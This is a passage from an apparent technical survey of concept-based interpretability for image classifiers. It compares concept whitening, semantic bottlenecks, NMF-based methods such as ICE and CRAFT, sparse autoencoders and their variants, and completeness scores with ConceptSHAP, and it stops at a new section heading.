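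For ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the residual averaged 65.9 per cent. Some of it was unavoidable, since 660 vectors cannot span the last layer's 2,048 dimensions. But Zhou and colleagues point out that even a very large dictionary might leave a residual, because the network may rely on visual features that match no human concept.

They also asked online workers to compare explanations. On average, the workers found these explanations more reasonable than heatmaps or the labelled channels of Network Dissection. The result also shows that people can be satisfied with an explanation that omits most of the score.

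### Building the concepts into the network

All of these methods rely on a trained network's activations separating concepts well enough for a labelled direction to be meaningful. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) see no reason to expect this, because the network wasn't trained to keep concepts apart. If all the activations lie far from the origin, for example, the vectors from the origin to any two concepts will point in nearly the same direction. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the activations for images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.74.

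Their remedy is a module that replaces one of the network's batch normalisation layers and works in two steps. The first step, whitening, subtracts the mean activation μ and multiplies by a matrix W chosen so that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Afterwards every axis has variance one and no two axes are correlated. Whitening alone does not fix the directions of the axes, because any rotation of whitened data is still white.

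The second step uses that freedom. Each labelled concept j gets its own axis qⱼ, and the module looks for the rotation Q that makes the concept's images score as high as possible on it:

maximise Σⱼ (mean of qⱼ·ψ(a) over the images of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ψ(a) is the whitened activation. Training alternates between the two goals. Most steps improve the classification with Q held still, and every twentieth batch the procedure updates Q using the concept images.

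In the brightness example, the filter tilted because brightness made the two neurons vary together. Whitening also removes this correlation. A least-squares detector fitted to white data points the same way as the difference of means, so the same direction both detects and encodes the concept.

Accuracy barely changed. Chen and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for one more pass over Places365, a dataset of scenes. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 54.5 to 53.9 per cent and VGG-16's from 53.6 to 53.3, while ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 each gained 0.2 percentage points. In ResNet-18, the similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. Adding an ordinary loss term for classifying the concepts did not produce this separation.

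These results are good, but the constraint is light, since each network in the accuracy tests had only three labelled axes and the rest, often hundreds, had no names. An axis can also fail to match its label. With the module in an early layer, the images highest on the "airplane" axis were white or grey objects on a blue background. Chen and colleagues reasonably regard this as a discovery about how the network builds up the concept, but a user who trusted the name would be misled. Because the method makes the axes perpendicular, their lack of overlap is not evidence of how the original network arranged its concepts.

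Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019), in *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, imposed a much stricter condition by making everything the later layers receive pass through a semantic bottleneck, a layer with one channel per labelled concept. They trained linear detectors for the concepts, inserted them into an existing network, and retrained the layers that follow. They tested this on street-scene segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, so the evidence applies to image classifiers only by analogy.

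*Semantic Bottlenecks* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2021), the fuller version of the work, used 70 concepts: 11 materials and 59 parts, such as car doors and bicycle chains. The segmentation network PSPNet had a mean intersection over union of 77.6 per cent without a bottleneck. Reducing 1,024 channels to the 70 concepts at a middle layer gave 77.4 per cent, and reducing 4,096 channels near the end gave 74.7 per cent. The choice of concepts matters when there are few of them. In the 2019 experiments, a late bottleneck scored 65.1 per cent with 36 concepts and 26.0 per cent with 6.

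One test suggests that the network uses the concepts as named. When Losch and colleagues set all positive evidence for building parts to zero, with the bottleneck in a middle layer, the score for "building" dropped from 91.4 per cent to 0, while the score for "car" hardly changed. But when they compared concepts relevant to streets with irrelevant ones, the difference in pixel accuracy was negligible once there were 86 concepts. Apparently, enough graded detector outputs can carry the information required for the task, whatever their labels. High accuracy with a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concepts as named.

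Marcos et al. (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, point to a different problem, that the network between the bottleneck and the output is still highly non-linear and hard to study. Replacing it with a linear layer would make each concept's role clear, but would also force each concept to contribute independently of the others.

Another drawback of concept whitening and bottlenecks is that they change the network, so they explain the new network rather than the original. They don't help someone who needs to know why an already deployed classifier made a mistake.

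### Letting text supply the labels

Labelled images are expensive, which is one reason researchers keep using the same collection, Broden. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (July 2026), Akash, Bhusal and colleagues replaced the human labels with text. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, then scores how well each description fits each part of each image. The method draws a small red circle on the image to direct CLIP to a particular spot.

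This gives a matrix S with a row for every image position and a column for every description. The classifier's activations at the same positions form a matrix A. Language-anchored decomposition then solves

A ≈ SWᵀ, with every entry of W at least zero.

Ordinary factorisation methods learn both matrices, and someone then has to name the results. Here the text fixes S, and the method learns only the directions in W. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and solves for the scores without using CLIP. The classifier does not change.

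Like the pattern-based CAV, the fit predicts activations from concept scores, so the columns of W are encoding directions. It also handles all 25 concepts at once, which should help separate the zebra from the grass behind it if "grass" is one of the concepts.

Akash and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes. They measured how far the prediction recovered as they added the top concepts (insertion) and how far it degraded as they removed them (deletion), with higher scores better on both. The method scored 0.973 on insertion and 0.902 on deletion. When they let the procedure learn S freely, deletion fell to 0.507, and they conclude that language steers the method towards directions that matter to the classifier. I would not read too much into that comparison, because CRAFT and FACE, two established methods that use no text, scored 0.808 and 0.939 on deletion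 in the same tests. Language is therefore not the only way to find such directions.

These scores also measure whether the directions matter, not whether their names are correct. If CLIP confuses "maple neck" with the whole guitar, W will contain a direction for the guitar labelled "maple neck", and the insertion score may still be excellent.

### Unknown concepts and unrepresentative examples

The most serious objection to starting from labels is that they can only test what somebody already suspects. One of VGG-16's channels, for example, picked up watermarks on photographs of safes. Anyone who thought of watermarks could collect examples and run TCAV, but hardly anyone would think of them. Prompting a language model to describe a safe will produce features such as a dial and a steel door. Generating candidates from text gives a longer list with less work, but the list is still limited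 to things people say about the class, and the worst cues a classifier relies on are usually things nobody would say about it. The residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition measures how much the labelled concepts leave out, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

The other difficulty is that a direction can only be as good as its examples. Part of this problem is ordinary noise, and using the pattern helps with that. When Pahde and colleagues reduced the number of examples or deliberately mislabelled some, filters deteriorated faster than patterns. Filters also varied with the random seed and with the strength of regularisation, which the user has to choose.

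Bias in the examples is harder to deal with. Kim and colleagues learned a CAV for "CEO" from ImageNet photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the executives in the photographs wore suits and ties. TCAV's significance test doesn't protect against this bias, because it draws new random photographs for each of the 500 runs but keeps the same concept photographs. If most of those show suits, the suits will influence every run, and the result would be highly significant and stable even though it partly reflected clothing. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting images in this way to reveal such biases. This is good advice, but it again relies on a person noticing what the pictures have in common.

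## The case for finding directions in the activations themselves

Researchers can only use labels to test concepts that somebody has already thought of. The alternative is to find units in the activations first and name them afterwards. If many photographs shift a layer's activations in the same direction, an algorithm can find that direction without labels, and a person can then look at the photographs and decide what they have in common.

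These methods sometimes give surprising results. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied one to Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For the class "basketball", the most important unit was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. Someone listing concepts to test with TCAV would have put the ball first and might never have included jerseys.

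Activations contain a great many regularities, though, and the choice of method largely decides which of them become units.

### One problem, four constraints

Most of these methods solve the same problem. A researcher stacks the activations in a matrix A, with one row per image or per position, then looks for a dictionary D (one atom per column) and a matrix of codes Z (one row per activation) that minimise

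‖A − ZDᵀ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. On its own this has endless solutions, because for any invertible matrix M the pair ZM and M⁻¹Dᵀ has the same product as Z and Dᵀ. The units therefore depend on what else the researcher demands of Z and D. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the main methods differ in exactly this:

- k-means clustering allows one atom per activation, so each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise zero.
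- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular atoms of length one, DᵀD = I.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both Z and D.
- A sparse autoencoder computes Z from A with a small neural network and allows only a few non-zero entries in each row.

In the fur-and-wheel layer, for example, fur lies along (2,1) and wheel along (1,2). Suppose k-means has put one cluster centre at (6,3), among the furry images, and the other at (3,6), among the wheels. The activation (7,5), which has 3 of fur and 1 of wheel, is closer to the first centre, so its code is "fur" and omits the wheel. A cluster centre is at least an average of real activations, but k-means cannot describe an image as a mixture because it assigns each image to a single cluster.

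PCA can rebuild every activation exactly, but its atoms may not match concepts a person would name. If fur and wheel vary independently and by the same amount, the first atom points along (1,1) and the second along (1,−1). The first code rises with either concept, and the second measures fur minus wheel. PCA cannot recover the fur and wheel directions, (2,1) and (1,2), because its atoms must be perpendicular and these are not. Fel and colleagues add that PCA follows variance, so within the class "dog" it may miss the dog's head, which is in every picture and hardly varies.

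NMF rules out (1,−1), but it does not uniquely identify fur and wheel. Every activation lies in the wedge between (2,1) and (1,2), and any two non-negative atoms that enclose this wedge, such as the original neurons (1,0) and (0,1), reconstruct the data perfectly. Sparsity favours the concepts because an image of fur alone needs one atom if the atoms are fur and wheel, but two if they are the neurons. Although researchers in practice use far fewer atoms than neurons, which prevents NMF from returning the neurons, its solution is still generally not unique.

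On ten ImageNet classes, at the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, 44 per cent of NMF's code entries were zero, compared with 95 per cent for k-means and none for PCA. Despite this sparsity, NMF's reconstruction error, 0.57, was only slightly above PCA's.

### Why non-negative atoms suit a ReLU layer

A layer that ends in ReLU never produces a negative number. PCA doesn't enforce this constraint, so its reconstructions can contain negative entries, which the rest of the classifier never receives in normal use. NMF reconstructions are always non-negative. NMF atoms also cannot cancel each other, so every active atom adds to the total, much as parts add up to an object.

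The many zeros that ReLU produces also tend to make both the atoms and the codes sparse without any explicit penalty. If a neuron is at zero, an active atom with a positive weight on that neuron causes an error that no other atom can cancel. The simplest way to avoid this error is to set the atom's weight there to zero or leave the atom out of the code.

Because NMF requires non-negative atoms, it can't capture a concept that raises some neurons' activations while lowering others', although a network could easily represent a concept that way. NMF also doesn't apply to layers with negative outputs, which include the last stage of ConvNeXt and most layers of a vision transformer.

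### ACE and ICE

ACE (automated concept-based explanation) is the method that found the basketball jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 images of a class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They enlarged every segment to the size of a normal input, passed it through the classifier and recorded the activation at a late layer. They then grouped the segments by activation using k-means, discarded those far from their cluster's centre and ranked the clusters by TCAV score. For police vans, the top clusters included the tyres and the police logo.

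Two of these steps cause problems. A segment is not rectangular, so the space around it has to be filled, and the classifier was never trained on such images. Discarding segments also loses information, and nobody can tell how much of the classifier's behaviour the remaining clusters cover.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) avoids both problems by dropping the segments. Its method, ICE, doesn't need them because a convolutional layer already gives an activation for each position.

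Take 100 images of one class and the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which has a grid of 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels. Stacking all the positions of all the images gives a matrix V with 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. NMF with 10 atoms then approximates it as

V = SP + U.

Each row of P is an atom, S gives the amount of each atom at each position, and U is what remains unexplained. For a new image, ICE keeps P fixed and solves only for S. An atom's 49 scores, placed back on the grid, form a rough map of where the concept is. To show a user what an atom means, Zhang and colleagues pick the images with the highest average score for that atom and highlight the regions where the map exceeds half of its range.

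ICE discards nothing before the factorisation, so a researcher can multiply S by P, feed the result to the rest of the classifier and measure how much the prediction changes. This is why the method is called "invertible". Zhang and colleagues also tried k-means and PCA in place of NMF. PCA stayed closest to the classifier's predictions, but people matched its units to new images less reliably than they matched NMF's, which fits the fur-and-wheel example.

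### CRAFT

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) returned to pieces of images but used rectangular crops, which classifiers commonly see during training. They start from all the images that the classifier assigns to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels. They enlarge random crops of these images, compute the activations, and average over positions to get one vector per crop. NMF then finds the atoms by alternating between two easier problems, solving for the codes with the atoms fixed and for the atoms with the codes fixed. No step raises the error, but the end point may be only a local minimum.

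To code a new image with activation a, CRAFT solves

minimise ‖a − Dz‖² subject to z ≥ 0.

Solving the restricted problem is better than computing an unrestricted code and deleting its negative numbers. For the activation (5,1), deleting the −1 of wheel gave (6,3), a squared error of 5. The restricted solution is 2.2 of fur and no wheel, which rebuilds the activation as (4.4, 2.2), with a squared error of 1.8.

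In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap didn't explain why. The two most influential atoms were for dirt and for ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

The main novelty of CRAFT is its recursion. A classifier has to group the images of a class together by its last layer, so different concepts can merge along the way. If an atom seems to mix several concepts, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This gives a set of sub-concepts, and the user can repeat the step. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop with its parent group and its sub-group, and asked which it fitted better. About three in four answers favoured the sub-group. This supports the recursion, although a crop will often seem to fit a narrower group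 better simply because the group is narrower.

They also criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the stacking step, which uses the same atoms for every position and doesn't record where a row came from. The two patches of grass could still get different codes, but only if the network's activations for them differ.

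### Splitting one neuron into several directions

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) start from a single neuron, which may suit a researcher who wants to explain a puzzling neuron without factorising the whole layer. They take the 100 images that activate the neuron most and record the full layer's activations for each image, averaged over positions. They choose the number of clusters by hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups until they are further apart than a set distance. They then assign the images to clusters with k-means, remove outliers and drop clusters of fewer than five images. The mean activation of each remaining cluster, scaled to length one, is a concept vector.

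One neuron near the end of Inception-V3 responded to both apples and sports fields, and O'Mahony and colleagues' method gave a separate vector for each. Another neuron responded to many kinds of elliptical shape, and the method gave only one vector for it. Most of the neurons they examined in this layer were polysemantic to some degree. The method uses only the similarity between images' activations in that layer, whereas *PURE* uses the connections that feed the neuron.

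As evidence that the new vectors are better than the neuron, O'Mahony and colleagues report that the activations in a cluster have much higher cosine similarity to the concept vector than to the neuron's axis. This result was almost inevitable because the concept vector is the average of those activations. The average also includes whatever they share with the activations of all other images, which can be a lot in a ReLU layer. Subtracting the mean activation of other images, as the pattern-based CAV does, would remove this shared part.

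The results also depend on the distance setting. A third neuron responded to underwater scenes, some with scuba divers. At one setting the divers got their own vector, and at a larger one they merged with the rest. Neither result is wrong, because the activations contain both the broad group and the narrow one, and the researcher chooses between them.

### Sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally build a separate dictionary for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one dictionary for the whole dataset. Its encoder and decoder are

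z = σ(Wa + b)  
â = Dz + c,

where a is the activation, z its code and â the rebuilt activation. W and D are matrices of weights, b and c are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries of z to zero. The classic version minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ·Σᵢ|zᵢ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of code, and λ sets the price.

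NMF has to solve a small optimisation problem for each new activation, while an SAE only multiplies by W, adds b and applies σ. The SAE also learns from small batches, using standard neural network tools. This makes it practical to train on very large datasets. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on more than 250 million image patches per pass over the data.

Each unit of an SAE has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a study of language models, describes the first as reading from the activation and the second as writing to it. Pahde and colleagues drew the same distinction for CAVs, between a filter and a pattern. Some researchers use the same vector for both, which leaves fewer weights to learn. In the fur-and-wheel layer, the fur unit would then also pick up part of any wheel in the image, though this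 interference is small if the atoms are nearly perpendicular.

### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

An SAE for a layer of 768 neurons may have 8,192 atoms to allow for superposition. If the layer represents more features than it has neurons, a dictionary with one atom per neuron has too few atoms to give each feature its own, so some atoms must stand for mixtures of features. An overcomplete dictionary, which has more atoms than neurons, at least has room for all the features.

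Having more atoms than dimensions makes the codes ambiguous. For example, (3,3) could be 3 of stripes or 1 each of fur and wheel. An SAE uses the stripes code because it needs only one atom. With atoms of length one, that code also has a slightly lower L1 penalty, 4.24 compared with 4.47 for fur and wheel. If the picture shows a furry seat on wheels, the stripes code is wrong. An SAE can be accurate overall only if few concepts appear together.

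A network with superposition needs a large dictionary to describe its features, but the success of a large dictionary doesn't prove superposition, because an SAE will generally use the atoms it has in some way. The dictionaries from class-by-class methods are also overcomplete when combined. Ten atoms for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 10,000, far more than the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last layers.

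### How to keep the code sparse

As a side effect, the L1 penalty makes the code of every active unit too small and sets weak ones to zero. If an image contains an amount c of a single atom of length one, the SAE minimises (c − z)² + λz, which gives z = c − λ/2. With c = 3 and λ = 1, the code is 2.5. Training can also lower the penalty simply by making the atoms longer and the codes smaller, so researchers either fix the atoms' length or multiply each code by its atom's length before applying the penalty.

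Newer variants limit the number of active atoms instead of penalizing the size of their activations. Suppose the encoder outputs 4.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for a busy image patch, and 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for a patch of plain sky.

TopK keeps the k largest values in each code without shrinking them, and it has no λ to tune. With k = 2, it keeps 4.0 and 1.2 for the busy patch and 0.3 and 0.2 for the sky. It therefore drops a strong value from the busy patch but keeps two weak ones for the sky.

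BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch. With an average budget of two features per patch, it keeps the four largest values across the two patches (4.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3), three from the busy patch and one from the sky patch. A patch's code then depends on what else is in the batch, which would make no sense in use, so a fixed threshold replaces this selection after training.

JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each unit, passes values above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. With thresholds of 0.5, the busy patch keeps three values and the sky keeps none. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually changes nothing and occasionally makes a value jump. The ordinary gradient is therefore useless, and training has to use a smoothed approximation.

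(Matching-pursuit SAEs replace the encoder altogether and pick atoms one at a time.)

All of these variants can suffer from dead atoms, which never activate and so never improve. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports very consistent trends across SAE types and settings on ResNet, so the choice of variant may matter less there than the number of proposed variants suggests.

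### Feature splitting and absorption

A researcher also has to choose how many atoms the dictionary has, and the meaning of the units depends on this choice. A small dictionary may have one atom for dogs. In a larger one, separate atoms for huskies and poodles reduce the reconstruction error because the two breeds look different, and each image still needs only one of them. The single "dog" atom may then disappear. This effect, called feature splitting, is the same problem as in the scuba-diver example, with dictionary size in place of the distance setting, and there is no natural size to choose.

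Absorption is more troublesome because it can make a unit's name misleading. Suppose every dog adds a direction d to the activation and a husky also adds h, where d and h are perpendicular unit vectors. Ideally, the code for a husky would have two active atoms, dog and husky, each with a value of 1, giving an L1 norm of 2. But the SAE could instead learn the combined atom (d + h)/√2. A husky would then activate only this atom, with a value of about 1.41, and the dog atom would be inactive. The reconstruction is identical, and the sparsity penalty is lower whether the SAE counts active atoms or adds up their values.

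The dog unit now responds to dogs other than huskies. The sparsity that makes the code readable also causes this gap. A person who looks at the unit's top images will see dogs of many breeds and call it "dog", with no sign of the exception. Anyone who uses the unit to check whether the classifier has detected a dog will get the wrong answer for huskies.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to prevent this by training several dictionaries inside one another. The first 500 atoms, say, must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 2,000, then all 8,000, and the loss adds up the errors:

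Σᵢ ‖a − D₁…ₘᵢ z₁…ₘᵢ − c‖²,

where mᵢ is the size of the i-th dictionary. If the first 500 atoms include one for dogs and none for huskies, the dog atom has to be active on huskies, or the smallest dictionary will rebuild them badly. Broad concepts therefore tend to stay whole in the early atoms and details come later. The price is usually a somewhat worse reconstruction from the full dictionary, and the researcher still has to choose the sizes.

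Most work on splitting and absorption concerns language models, where researchers can check a unit against exact facts such as a word's first letter. Few checks for images are that exact, so it's hard to say how common absorption is in classifiers.

### Filling the gaps in InceptionV1

In an early application of SAEs to a classifier, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024), Gorton trained L1 SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues had studied polysemantic neurons. The dictionaries were two to eight times as large as the part of the layer they covered. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations were missing. Gorton found SAE units that matched the known neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. She checked this with artificial curves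 of known orientation and radius, which is better evidence than the images that most activate a unit.

Another neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into three units: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve unit became weaker and the single-curve units stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows how much the units depend on a setting the researcher controls. Gorton presents these as examples rather than a systematic survey.

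Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued into the middle layers with TopK SAEs that kept 32 atoms active. Some units there responded to animals facing left or right, some to animal parts and, in later layers, some to particular dog breeds. Both studies mostly sampled positions with large activations because most positions show background. This saves a lot of computation, but the dictionaries capture less about backgrounds, where a classifier's shortcuts often are.

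### Does changing a unit change the prediction?

Finding a recognisable unit does not establish that the classifier uses it. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested this by editing a classifier's weights. The network was a ResNet-18 adapted to Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik trained an L1 autoencoder on its last pooled layer, without a ReLU, so the codes could be negative. Each class turned out to have one dominant unit. To suppress a unit, the method changes the final weight from neuron j to class i to

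wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|dⱼ|),

where dⱼ is the atom's entry for neuron j and α sets the strength. With α = 2 and an entry of 0.3, the weight falls to 40 per cent of its old value.

Suppressing the "church" unit brought accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other nine classes. This is less impressive than it sounds because, with ten classes and a layer just before the output, a dominant unit for "church" is nearly equivalent to the class output. A simple weight edit that Flovik computed from a single church image, without an autoencoder, worked about as well. The formula also weakens whole neurons in proportion to the atom's entries, which is not quite the same as removing the atom.

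A unit for towers responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, presumably because churches have other identifying features, such as stained glass. It also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, possibly because towers had counted as evidence against that class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, more units were shared between classes and suppression had larger side effects.

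*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) reports a much weaker effect. The classifier was a ConvNeXt that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy, and the SAE had 8,192 atoms for 768 channels. Sharma chose eight units with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. Blurring the patch and its neighbours, a block of up to three by three positions, changed the predicted class in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for a random block. But setting the unit to zero at all 49 positions never changed the prediction. It lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average, whereas blurring lowered it by 4.5.

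So the units responded to parts of the image that matter, but no single unit mattered much. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for an aircraft being spread over many units, which is plausible. The comparison is also uneven, since blurring a block removes everything in it and not just the landing gear. Splitting may contribute too, because if several units share one human concept, deleting one of them will understate the concept's importance. The landing-gear units were each specific to one type of aircraft, with all 50 top patches coming from the Boeing 737 for one unit and from the Dash 8 for another. Passenger windows also had one unit for business jets and another for airliners.

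Results from CLIP, which was not trained as a classifier, support the same conclusion. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports that setting the most active SAE units to zero together sharply reduces accuracy. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 to 15 per cent of SAE units can steer the model's output. The proportion was about the same for neurons, so the SAE's advantage was having thousands more units to choose from.

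### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

A dictionary can always rebuild activations better by using more atoms at once, so a fair comparison has to hold sparsity constant. Fel, Lubana and colleagues did this for DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without class labels, by giving each method 2,000 atoms and keeping 90 per cent of them inactive. They scored each method by R², the share of the activations' variance that its reconstruction accounts for.

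| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 |
| L1 SAE | 0.84 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 |
| Convex-NMF | 0.55 |

DINOv2's activations can be negative, which rules out ordinary NMF. Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms have any sign, and Convex-NMF requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations. SAEs also performed best on the other networks in Fel and colleagues' comparison, including ConvNeXt.

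This large gap probably reflects how the methods were fitted more than what they can express. These SAEs have non-negative codes and unrestricted atoms, so any SAE solution also satisfies the constraints of Semi-NMF. The best Semi-NMF of equal sparsity therefore cannot be worse than the best SAE. Fel and colleagues fitted both NMF variants by gradient descent with an L1 penalty. Shrinkage from that penalty may explain part of the gap, and may also contribute to the L1 SAE's lower score. Tying the atoms to real data need not lower the score much either. The relaxed archetypal SAE, which keeps its atoms close to averages of activations so that repeated runs agree better, scored 0.89.

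The result doesn't settle the choice between an SAE and CRAFT either, because CRAFT was designed to use a handful of atoms for one class of a ReLU network, not 2,000 for a whole dataset. The codes are also not sparse enough for a person to read easily. With 10 per cent of 2,000 atoms active, the code for a single patch has about 200 entries.

Even a high R² can be misleading, because reconstruction error weights all variation equally, whether or not the classifier uses it. In the fur-and-wheel layer, PCA's first atom alone accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. But with only that atom, PCA reconstructs the activations for one unit of fur, (2, 1), and one unit of wheel, (1, 2), as the same point, (1.5, 1.5). The car score, −a₁ + 2a₂, should be 0 for the first and 3 for the second. After reconstruction it is 1.5 for both, because the classifier needed the 10 per cent of the variance that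 PCA dropped to tell them apart.

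## The case for letting the classifier's decisions choose the directions

Reconstruction error doesn't measure what the classifier uses, so minimising it can produce dictionary atoms for patterns that don't affect the output. Ranking the units afterwards, as ACE does with TCAV scores, makes it possible to discard irrelevant ones, but any relevant direction that the search missed will still be missing. Some researchers therefore use the classifier's output in the search itself.

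### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how well one could recover a classifier's predictions from the concepts alone. At each position in an image, they scale the activation to length one, take its dot product with each concept vector, set small products to zero and rescale the result. These scores, v(x), are all that remains of the image. A fitted map φ turns them back into activations, and the classifier's later layers, g, turn those into a prediction. The completeness of a set of concepts is

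η = (accuracy of g(φ(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance),

with the φ that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose the classifier is right on 90 per cent of images, guessing would be right on 10 per cent, and the concepts alone give 70 per cent. Completeness is then 60/80, or 0.75. Subtracting chance ensures that useless concepts score 0 rather than 0.11.

In practice φ is a small network with 500 hidden units. Yeh and colleagues send its output through the original network's later layers, which ties the score to the network they want to explain. A new classifier trained directly on the concept scores might have learned its own way of telling the classes apart. The tie is still fairly loose, because φ itself can do a lot of processing to extract information from badly chosen concepts.

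The formula also compares predictions with the true labels. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right on 80 per cent of images, and predictions made from its concepts are also right on 80 per cent but wrong on different images. Completeness is then 1, even though the two sets of predictions disagree on 40 per cent of the images. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the true labels with the model's own predictions, which seems right if the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.

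Feng and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV is closer to measuring whether it is necessary. For example, the concept "cat" is necessary but not sufficient for the class "Persian cat", while the concept "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary for the class "cat". A concept can therefore score high on one measure and low on the other without either measure being wrong.

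### Concepts that matter only together

Yeh and colleagues use an example to show why they score sets of concepts. Each of m concepts is present in a random half of the images, and the classifier answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present (the XOR function). Suppose there are three concepts, stripes, fur and wheel, and an image is known to have stripes and fur. The answer is "no" without a wheel and "yes" with one, so both answers are equally likely. The same holds for any other combination of two known concepts, so knowing two gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, which is chance, and a completeness of 0. Adding the third concept raises completeness to 1.

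TCAV would probably miss all three. Among the "yes" images, strengthening the wheel raises the "yes" score in half and lowers it in the other half, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which counts as no effect in its significance test. A search that adds one concept at a time would also fail, because no concept improves anything when added first or second.

If only the whole set has a score, someone has to divide the credit. Yeh and colleagues do this with ConceptSHAP, an application of the Shapley value from game theory. The importance of concept i is

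sᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(m − |S| − 1)!/m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. This is the average rise in completeness when concept i joins, over every order in which the concepts could be added. In the XOR example only the last concept to join raises completeness, and each of the three is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

Shapley values divide credit among overlapping concepts in the same way. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, hooves alone have 0.5, and both together have 0.7. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, which averages to 0.4. Hooves add 0.5 or 0.1, which averages to 0.3. Shapley values always add up to the completeness of the full set, here 0.7. They also give equal credit to interchangeable concepts and none to a concept that never helps. Calculating them exactly requires the completeness of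 every set of concepts, and the number of sets doubles with each extra concept, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the values by regression.

### Searching for a complete set

To discover concepts, Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept vectors and φ together so as to maximise

log P(correct class | v(x)) + λ₁ · (similarity of each concept to its nearest patches) − λ₂ · (similarity between concepts).

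The first term rewards completeness. The other two, together called a regulariser, are meant to make the concepts coherent. They pull each concept vector towards the K image patches closest to it, with K set to half the average number of images in a class, and push different concept vectors apart. Without them, the search could return any set of vectors that carried enough information, even if each one looked meaningless.

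Yeh and colleagues tested their method on artificial images with up to 15 shapes in random colours and positions. Only five of the shapes affected the labels, some of them through XOR rules. They had each method find five concepts, then showed graduate students the ten patches nearest to each concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. With their method, the students named all five relevant shapes. They named 3.9 on average with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and at most 3.0 with two versions of ACE.

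Both baselines, PCA and k-means, did better than chance without any information about the labels. Five shapes drawn at random from the 15 would include 1.7 relevant ones on average. Training had presumably already made the relevant shapes more prominent in the activations. The experiment supports using the output to choose directions, but it also suggests that a trained classifier's activations contain fewer irrelevant patterns than one might expect.

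On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method again reached the highest completeness of the methods compared. It did much worse when Yeh and colleagues removed the completeness term. PCA would maximise a version of the completeness score if the classifier's later layers preserved distances between activations, but the later layers of real classifiers don't.

### A virtual layer

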